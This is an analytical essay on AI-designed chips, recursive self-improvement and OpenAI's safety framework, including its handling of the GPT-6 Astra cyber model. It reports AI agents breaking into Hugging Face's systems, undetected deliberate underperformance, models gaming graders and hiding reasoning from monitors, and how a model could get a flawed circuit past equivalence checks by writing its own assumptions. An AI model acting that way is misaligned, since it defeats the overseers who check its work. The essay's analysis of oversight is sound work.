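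Faster design might also make specialised chips more attractive. Chip designers have to guess which AI models people will run two or three years later, when the chip is ready. OpenAI therefore made Jalapeño fairly general. For example, it decided against separate chips for reading a user's input and writing the answer, because the balance between the two keeps changing. With a shorter wait, designers could safely fit a chip more closely to a particular kind of model.

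The start-up Taalas takes this idea to an extreme with a chip that has a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. The chip runs that model extremely fast but cannot run a different one. A laboratory that replaces its best model every few months would have little use for such a chip if it took two years to arrive. Specialised chips are therefore worthwhile only if manufacturing time shrinks too, or if models stay in use for longer. Taalas tries to shorten manufacturing by changing only a few of the chip's layers for each new model.

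Cheaper design would also let more companies make their own chips. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design. The company wants to serve customers that have no chip designers, and its founders present the feedback between AI and chips as its purpose. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, but so far this funding is better evidence of investors' interest than of shorter design times.

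Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to build its own chip-design team. If it had started that month and needed as long as OpenAI did for Jalapeño, its first chip would enter service in January 2029. Halving the design time would bring that forward to May 2028. Until its own chip is ready, it will depend mainly on other companies' designs, including 5 gigawatts of Google's TPU 8i that Broadcom expects Anthropic to deploy in 2027. Anthropic's models could help improve those chips, but Google decides which changes go into a TPU and when.

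## Does AI chip design make a loss of human control more likely?

Using AI to design chips probably makes a loss of human control a little more likely, because it gives laboratories more computing power to develop models that they do not yet know how to control reliably. The gain in computing power is small so far, and the new circuits are not dangerous themselves. The serious disagreements are about how much faster AI research will go once better chips arrive, and whether laboratories will slow down when they need to.

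### AI takes over one more part of AI development

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions people make today, and that even a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

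Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If the risk stayed at 10% a year, it would be about 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*).

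These warnings are about AI progress in general. When Christiano said that laboratories "should stop that right now", he meant their work on algorithms, which is part of the software loop. Chips matter to this argument because they speed up that work.

Anthropic came closer to linking AI chip design with a loss of human control in June 2026. In the blog post *When AI Builds Itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic* (2026). According to Outlook Business, they also argued that AI is currently limited by chips, power grids and bandwidth, not by intelligence. If they are right, an AI that designs better chips is removing one of the main limits on AI.

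The argument becomes stronger as AI takes over more of the other work. Suppose a laboratory needs 20 weeks to produce a new model, with ten weeks of human work and ten weeks of waiting for computers. Chips twice as fast would cut the total to 15 weeks, making progress 1.33 times as fast. If AI had already cut the human work to one week, the total would be 11 weeks, and the same chips would cut it to six, making progress 1.83 times as fast. A modest improvement in chips could therefore matter much more in a few years than it does now.

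Faster progress is more dangerous only if safety work falls behind. A laboratory can also use extra computing power to test its models, monitor them and study why they misbehave. The evidence on whether safety work is keeping up is mixed. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor but that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning. Laboratories could test whether safety work is keeping up by planting misbehaviour in each new generation of models and measuring how much of it they catch. If the share rose as models became more capable, the case for alarm would be much weaker. However, OpenAI failed to catch any of Astra's deliberate underperformance in one test, which supports the alarmed view.

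### The case that this is ordinary engineering

Engineers have used software to design chips for decades, and OpenAI's models fit into the same process. Established design software checked each change the models made at AMD, as 快科技 notes. SemiAnalysis takes Jalapeño's schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but also credits a strong team, a lot of money and pragmatic decisions.

The Chinese commentary account 底线思维 (2026) makes a broader argument against alarm in *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), a reply to Pachocki's claim that AI is "grown more than designed". It argues that people choose the data, the training goal and the optimisation method, and can switch the training off, so they may still be able to control a system that nobody can fully explain.

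The essay is about AI models, but its argument works better for circuits. Engineers can state exactly what a multiplier should do and prove that a new version does it, but nobody can do either for a large AI model. An off switch also helps only if someone notices a reason to use it, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems before OpenAI paused some of its training in July.

At AMD, people also decided what each block should do and which changes to manufacture. But such decisions can become a formality if a model delivers 500 checked improvements overnight and an engineer simply approves the list. AMD could show how much control people really have by publishing how many changes passed every check but were still rejected, and why.

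The argument from ordinary engineering is convincing about the chips themselves, but it does not address the worry about speed, because a chip that works correctly runs a dangerous model just as well as a safe one.

### What can a check show about a circuit nobody reads?

A completed equivalence check is strong evidence even if no person has read the new circuit. Suppose a model hid a trigger in a multiplier that made it return the wrong product for one pair of 64-bit numbers. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss that pair. An equivalence proof has to cover every pair, so it would fail and reveal the trigger.

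Engineers can also keep the old RTL as the readable version, much as programmers read their source code rather than the machine code a compiler produces. This still works after many rounds of changes, because if each version is equivalent to the one before it, the latest version does what the human-written one did.

But the check compares two circuits, so the new one passes only if it repeats any mistakes in the original. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, got some divisions slightly wrong because a few entries were missing from a table inside the chip. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. If an AI had made the division circuit smaller and proved it equivalent to the original, the smaller circuit would have had the same error.

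The proof also covers only the inputs that engineers have declared legal. Suppose a block accepts four commands but the rest of the chip sends only three of them. Engineers can tell the software to ignore the fourth, and a model can then save space by letting the circuit do anything when that command arrives. If a later version of the chip sends the fourth command, the proof no longer applies.

A model that wrote these assumptions itself could get almost any circuit through the check by declaring the difficult inputs illegal. Christiano worries about this sort of gaming. People can guard against it with fairly little effort by writing the assumptions themselves, or at least reading them, because they are usually much shorter than the circuit.

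The comparison does not cover some properties. Multiplying by zero is easy, so a new multiplier might finish early when one of its inputs is zero. If the surrounding blocks can accept results at any time, the engineers may have set up the check to ignore delays, and the new multiplier will pass. An attacker who measures the delay could then tell when a secret number is zero. A circuit's power use can reveal secrets in a similar way.

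The problem is larger when a model designs a circuit from a written specification, because engineers have no original circuit to compare it with. They can still prove particular properties, such as that a processor never gets stuck, but someone has to think of each property first. They depend on tests for everything else.

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) tested a processor designed by AI agents by loading it onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. The researchers ran CoreMark, a standard speed test, for 10.95 seconds, just above its ten-second minimum. They also ran 18 of the 19 programs in another collection, because the last one didn't fit into the processor's memory. These tests are good evidence that the processor handles those programs, and better evidence than a simulation would give, but they don't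 rule out errors when it runs other programs.

It therefore becomes more important for people to understand AI-written circuits as models move from rewriting blocks to designing them, which OpenAI wants to achieve with GPT-Synopsys. How much people need to understand the circuits AMD has already sent to the factory depends mostly on whether the proof finished for every changed block and who wrote the assumptions. Neither company has published this information.

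### Is hardware the safer route?

Some observers think a shortage of hardware will delay a loss of human control. Parekh (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws*, mentions Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left the industry because he feared that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. But Parekh expects that the necessary computing power won't exist for years, and calls the shortfall a "Grand Canyon". James (2026), in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, similarly interprets Anthropic's June post to mean that developers need more computing power before they risk losing control of their models.

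If AI has to progress, there are good reasons to prefer progress in hardware. New chips are much harder to hide than new algorithms, and they come from only a few advanced factories. Governments can count them and block their export. OpenAI's June 2026 policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, relies on this when it asks the United States for stronger export controls and describes leadership in computing as "a frontier safety strategy".

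However, people who think a lack of computing power is holding back dangerous AI have more reason to worry about AI that improves chips. The delay also ends once laboratories install the chips, which then speed up the software loop. Pachocki writes that real progress in algorithms tends to go along with access to computing power.

To see how much time this could take away, suppose dangerous AI would need ten times the computing power a laboratory has today.

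| What changes each year | Time until the laboratory has enough |
|---|---|
| Computing power grows 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| Better algorithms also cut the requirement to a third | 14 months |
| Extra chips help researchers cut it to a quarter instead | 12 months |

The 2.5-fold growth is Epoch AI's estimate for the chips sold each quarter, and the other figures are invented. Most of the lost time comes from algorithms that improve anyway. The extra speedup from chips accounts for only two months in this example, but it would account for more if research depended heavily on computing power.

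The answer depends largely on how much algorithmic progress relies on chips. A laboratory could measure this by giving some research teams more chips and changing nothing else. If those teams' algorithms improved much faster, there would be little reason to treat hardware progress as safe. OpenAI did roughly the reverse in August when it cut the GPUs for Astra-class models, but it restricted access to the models at the same time, so the effect of the chips alone would be hard to separate.

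The time gained from slow chip manufacturing also helps only if someone uses it. OpenAI concedes in its June paper that policymakers have "limited visibility" into progress towards recursive self-improvement. It proposes that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, develop ways to measure this progress. CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before release. This would give the government more warning, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards, not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

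### Who gains when AMD's chips improve?

Jalapeño's gains stay with OpenAI, but AMD could put its new circuits into any future product, including ones that OpenAI's competitors buy. The CPU improvements could spread further, because ordinary servers use CPUs too.

OpenAI can profit from a better AMD chip even when a rival buys it, which gives it a financial reason to help AMD. I-Connect007 reports that, as part of their 2025 agreement, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares. Once OpenAI has earned the full warrant, every $10 rise in AMD's share price would add $1.6 billion to the warrant's value.

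Some rivals would gain more than others. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their own AI chips, as Axios notes, so they depend less on AMD. A developer without a chip team would benefit more if AMD passes on the savings. American export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. 底线思维 objects to this kind of inequality in the debate about slowing down. It argues that a company that is behind and agrees to slow down may never catch up, and that shared safety standards could protect the leaders' position by law.

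It is unclear whether safety is better or worse served when many laboratories share the gains from better chips. If only OpenAI benefits, its lead grows, and it could use that lead to slow down without falling behind or to gain more power over everyone else. If all laboratories benefit, none gains an advantage, but all have less time for safety work. For example, if a laboratory is six months ahead and willing to spend the whole lead on safety work, chips that make every laboratory 10% faster would let its competitors close the gap in about five and a half months (6 ÷ 1.1).

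Wider access also lets more developers train and run powerful models, including some developers with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's. On balance, spreading the gains probably raises the risk slightly, as long as laboratories compete this closely. AMD could make the question much easier to answer by disclosing which products contain the changes and roughly how its sales divide between AI developers and other customers.

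### OpenAI's statements on recursive self-improvement

In its June policy paper, OpenAI reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". It described RSI as AI development that AI itself accelerates, and said it could be the most important safety issue of the coming decade. Three months later, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

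| | What RSI means | Is it happening? | Should OpenAI pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 June | AI speeds up AI development | There are early signs | The paper asks governments to measure and oversee it |
| Pachocki, 6 September | AI plays a growing role in its own development | The current path leads there | OpenAI directs its research towards it, with people involved |
| Lehane, 9 September | AI systems drive successive generations independently | No | Only once it is safe |

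The June and September statements agree that AI already speeds up some research while people remain in charge. "Early signs" of a process can also appear before the complete process has begun.

Lehane's definition of recursive self-improvement is narrower than the June definition. He writes that the work OpenAI's research agents already do "is not recursive self-improvement", but it qualifies under the June definition because AI is speeding up AI development. If Congress wrote the June definition into a law, that law would cover OpenAI's current research and probably the work on Jalapeño. Under Lehane's definition, neither would count until people had largely dropped out of the process.

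The Preparedness Framework is closer to Lehane's view, since it equates recursive self-improvement with fully automated AI R&D. But its Critical threshold depends on what a model can do, so a model that could do all the research alone would cross it even if OpenAI supervised every step.

Lehane's and Pachocki's statements are harder to reconcile. Pachocki writes that "we focus OpenAI research towards RSI" because it is the only way to stay at the frontier, while Lehane writes that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous RSI until it is safe. Both can be true if OpenAI is building automated researchers that people supervise, which Lehane says is its aim. Yet most of the technology is the same with or without supervision. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes that self-improving AI and an automated alignment researcher look like very similar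 goals, and that OpenAI isn't trying to steer away from the first. According to Kahn's reporting, OpenAI admitted in September that it does not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely.

OpenAI could show that its automation is supervised rather than autonomous by publishing a list of decisions it will not hand over to AI, such as whether to start a large training run, and letting outside assessors confirm that people still make them. Without such a list, outsiders would struggle to tell whether people are supervising the AI or only formally approving what it decides.

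### Pachocki on chips and the pace of progress

In his essay, Pachocki describes automated AI research as a more dramatic way of turning computing power into intelligence, and says that, as part of it, "AI will improve the computational substrate itself". OpenAI's chief scientist therefore sees better hardware as part of recursive self-improvement, although the Preparedness Framework's definition of its self-improvement category does not mention hardware. He does not estimate how much hardware would contribute.

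He is more worried about whether people can still see what their models are doing. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. He says this is becoming less reliable for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to train many of those messages directly, which may teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. Better chips could make this last problem worse if laboratories use them for more pretraining.

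Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also says one reason to continue quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular, and 底线思维 finds the same fault in Pachocki's plan to have AI systems that people don't fully understand help with research on understanding AI.

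The criticism is partly fair. Wanting both stronger defences and a speed limit is consistent. But Pachocki does not explain how a laboratory should decide when the need for defence outweighs its doubts about safety, and a company under competitive pressure could always decide that it does.

He expects AI progress to be limited increasingly by how confident laboratories are in their monitoring. If laboratories respect that limit, better chips add little danger, because a laboratory waiting for better monitoring would not use the extra computing power to train a more capable model, and might use it to improve the monitoring. If they ignore the limit, better chips let them train the next poorly understood model sooner. The best evidence that laboratories respect the limit would be a laboratory that had the chips for a larger training run, doubted its monitoring, and waited. OpenAI's pause in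 July is only a partial example, because it came after the Hugging Face break-in.

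## What would OpenAI have to do if a model crossed the Critical threshold?

If a model crossed the Critical threshold for AI Self-improvement, OpenAI's policy would require it to halt development until it had specified safeguards strict enough for that level. OpenAI would both specify the safeguards and judge whether they were good enough. The only precedent is Astra, which reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused parts of the work on Astra for a few weeks and released the model about a month after its first public warning.

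### The duty to halt

Under the Preparedness Framework, the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying safeguards is much quicker than building them, but a separate rule requires a model at the Critical level to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI must therefore stop, decide what protection the model needs, and resume only the work that has this protection.

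The framework describes safeguards and security controls for High in its appendix but has no standard for Critical, so OpenAI would have to write one when a model reached that level or shortly before. OpenAI promises to start as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

A model that crossed the Critical threshold could do all of AI research alone, so OpenAI could not convincingly argue, as it can at High, that the model is safe because it is unable to carry out harmful tasks by itself. OpenAI would have to rely on other evidence, such as reliable behaviour in new situations, close monitoring, or a lack of access to anything the model could damage.

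The meaning of "development" is also unclear. A model that can improve AI is dangerous mainly because of the models it helps to build. If OpenAI stopped training the model but kept using it for AI research, AI progress would continue at the same dangerous speed. A halt therefore makes sense only if it also covers the model's use in research, and OpenAI could add one sentence to say that it does.

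During a halt, AMD would keep manufacturing its existing circuits, and data centres would keep installing new hardware. If OpenAI's computing capacity grows as fast as the world's, about 2.6-fold a year, it will be about 1.6 times as large after a six-month halt (2.6^0.5 ≈ 1.6). OpenAI would therefore need safeguards for the more capable model it could train after the halt, as well as for the one that caused it.

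The public might not hear about a halt. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", which may not include a model that only its own staff use. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations.

### If a competitor has weaker safeguards

Section 4.3 of the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer creates or releases a comparably capable system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that OpenAI's caution prevents less harm when the same danger exists elsewhere. For example, if criminals can get help with cyberattacks from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents few attacks by refusing to help them.

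OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust its safeguards only under three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The framework lists the halt among its safeguard guidelines, so OpenAI could probably use this clause to shorten or skip one.

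The clause should be harder to use for self-improvement than for cyberattacks. A competitor can use an automated researcher internally for months without releasing it, so OpenAI would struggle to confirm that it exists. Anthropic's statement to investors about its own, twofold threshold would not be enough confirmation.

The condition about overall risk is also hard to meet, because a second lab that automates its research pressures the first to go faster, and either one could lose control of a model. By contrast, a second unprotected hacking model may add little danger if attackers already have the first.

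The requirement to stay ahead of the competitor is weak if the competitor is careless. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 9 and the competitor at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet it. The main protection is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in |
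| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| By 8 September | Presented GPT-6 Astra as a current model |

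OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion the night before its 7 August warning, after a few days of test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI had already voluntarily told the White House, and that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing work on its own model because of hacking risks.

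OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let others continue in more isolated environments. It moved safety research into those environments first. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said the slowdown was not a pause on all research, training or products. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing" and signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier.

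OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated systems now monitor its most capable models during training and testing, and alert staff who can stop the work. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the inference it covers. A chip that is 20% more efficient could run both the model and its monitors on the electricity that the model alone used to need.

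By 1 September, OpenAI had strong evidence of Astra's abilities. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. That day, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulation inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

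These are large improvements, but in the first result, about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI therefore added other protections. It also offered the most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The second result is less reassuring because OpenAI has a limited ability to notice when a model deliberately hides what it can do.

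It is debatable whether OpenAI obeyed its own duty to halt, because it restarted the large training run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical, so development was never fully stopped while Astra held that rating. OpenAI can reply that it acted on suspicion alone, earlier than it had to. It had also specified stricter controls by the day of the first warning, and under the framework the halt lasts only until the safeguards are specified. On that reading, the duty to halt can begin and end within a day, and the main protection is the requirement to have working safeguards during development.

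### Would OpenAI handle self-improvement the same way?

The Astra case suggests that OpenAI would act on early evidence, pause the riskiest work, and resume once it was satisfied with its own safeguards. It is encouraging that the company delayed a valuable product before it was sure of the danger. But a Critical finding on self-improvement would be harder to make and to respond to.

A working attack on a well-protected browser is clear evidence of hacking ability, but no comparably clear demonstration exists for self-improvement. The lagging indicator takes months to observe, and the leading indicator depends on what OpenAI means by "superhuman". OpenAI might therefore spend a long time unable to rule out that a model is Critical, the position it was in on 7 August.

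Delay would also be riskier. OpenAI formally rated Astra 25 days after its first warning about the model. If OpenAI spent that long on a review while still using a model that made progress five times as fast as in 2024, it would gain 125 days of progress at the 2024 pace, about the same as the step from o1 to o3.

Several of Astra's safeguards would be of little use. OpenAI can train a model to refuse cyberattack requests and still sell it for other work, but a model that refused to do AI research would lose the ability that made it valuable to OpenAI's researchers. Limiting access to a small trusted group would not help much either, because the group would include those researchers, and their use of the model is what speeds up progress.

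Monitoring and isolation would still help, but OpenAI couldn't seal off the model's research entirely, as it can a hacking test, because the research is useful only if the resulting training code and new models get out. Someone would have to check them before OpenAI used them, which becomes harder as the model produces more. OpenAI could accept only what its staff can check, but it would then give up much of the speedup.

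### The dispute over the preparedness team

The assessment of a Critical model also depends on who does it. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, about a week before the first warning about Astra. Constantin, whose article was based on that report, wrote that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin was mainly concerned that no single team could now see all the risks together.

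OpenAI denied it the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

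The two sides largely agree on how OpenAI divides the work but disagree about whether the people who do it still form a team. The denial is somewhat reassuring about self-improvement, because it means one person is responsible for the subject. But someone has to combine the evidence from many parts of the company, including the chip designers. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do this. OpenAI could settle most of the matter by publishing who writes the Capabilities Report and which teams contribute to it.

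### What the law requires

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with two sets of rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. OpenAI designated the document as its official framework under the California law and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU code.

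The document covers self-improvement only as a possible cause of "loss of control", which OpenAI describes as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It divides loss of control into three tiers. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is escaping control.

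The top tier of the Frontier Governance Framework resembles the superhuman research scientist in the Preparedness Framework, but adds stealth. It has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's lagging indicator. A model that made AI progress five times as fast but was easy to monitor would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework, but might not reach the top tier of the Frontier Governance Framework.

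The document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only when the risk is that they get around human oversight. This is a significant gap for self-improvement, which depends mainly on internal use.

OpenAI's commitment to halt development appears to be voluntary. The Frontier Governance Framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development. When OpenAI introduced the Frontier Governance Framework, it said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI's leadership can also change the Preparedness Framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership appoints. OpenAI has committed to publish its reasons for any material change to the Frontier Governance Framework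 within 30 days.

### Government measurement of self-improvement

OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* explains how CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, could help measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. CAISI would set standards for these assessments, certify outside evaluators and coordinate their work. OpenAI argues that policymakers should not have to make decisions "in the dark".

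Certified evaluators would address a weakness, because OpenAI currently interprets its own thresholds. They could also compare laboratories. But they would still need a reliable method, and METR's evaluators were very unsure how to interpret the evidence even with access to Anthropic's internal data.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made a similar criticism of OpenAI's June policy paper in a commentary. The institute called the paper one of the first comprehensive frameworks from a leading developer, but found that OpenAI had described preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, in much more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the assessors. If Congress passed the detailed parts first, it could override California's rules before anyone knew how to measure what the new federal rules were meant to limit.

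Mowshowitz was more positive in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He agreed with giving responsibility to CAISI instead of the National Security Agency and called the paper "an excellent start", though he thought some of its priorities conflicted. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules based on what models can do and would support state laws until Congress acts. That makes a gap less likely in the short run but does not settle what a federal law should measure.

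### Shared standards and limits

*Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, extended these ideas to other countries. OpenAI called for a way to make national and international standards compatible, and for common measurements and incident-reporting rules. It wanted the United States to lead. The proposal came days before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to brief the UN Security Council (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*).

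Common measurements would be useful because laboratories' thresholds are hard to compare. But in the same post, OpenAI lists building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, so it would be helping to write the rules for something it is already building. American leadership may also strengthen the suspicion, expressed in 底线思维, that shared standards protect the leading companies. A global limit would work only if Chinese developers accepted those standards.

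In October, OpenAI promised in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to offer concrete proposals on pacing "soon". These would combine joint action by laboratories with government measures that change the laboratories' incentives. The following month, Pachocki called for industry-wide limits based on pretraining loss (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

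In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say they want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which laboratories agree on the limits and must have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

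Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits". In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, describes this as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

Downes is right that the proposal does not set a permanent ceiling, since models can keep getting smarter indefinitely if laboratories can raise the limit whenever they show that their safeguards work. But a temporary limit can still slow a laboratory down if someone outside it decides when to raise the limit. Whether Altman and Brockman's limits would do this depends on who judges the safeguards and what happens to a laboratory that exceeds the limit without approval.

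Such a system could be demanding at the recent pace of progress. Suppose laboratories had to demonstrate their safeguards each time pretraining loss fell by 0.02. At the pace METR measured for OpenAI since February 2026, a new demonstration would be due about every 47 days (0.02 ÷ 0.156 = 0.128 years), compared with about every 11 months at the earlier pace. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to declaring the safeguards sufficient, so at the recent pace laboratories would spend much of their time on these demonstrations or hurry through them.

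### Would any of these rules count gains from chips?

None of these rules and proposals would count AI-designed chips separately, but several would count some of their effects.

The Californian and European rules use computing thresholds. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Suppose a developer can afford 0.9 × 10^26 calculations. With chips that do 14% more work for the same money, it could afford 1.03 × 10^26, enough to bring its next model under California's law. The law would apply whether AI or people had improved the chips.

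A limit on pretraining loss would cover gains from better chips used for pretraining, because more computation usually lowers the loss. It would not cover most of the gains from an inference chip such as Jalapeño. Suppose a laboratory at the agreed limit replaces its GPUs with chips that do 1.5 times as much work per unit of power, and so runs 1.5 times as many research agents. Its research would probably speed up, although the model would be no smarter and its loss would not change.

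Government measurement of self-improvement could cover chips most fully, because OpenAI's proposal for CAISI uses the broader definition of recursive self-improvement, which probably includes chip design. But the evaluators would need information from chipmakers as well as laboratories. Only AMD can say which of its products contain the new circuits, and rules that apply only to developers of advanced AI models would not require AMD to disclose this.
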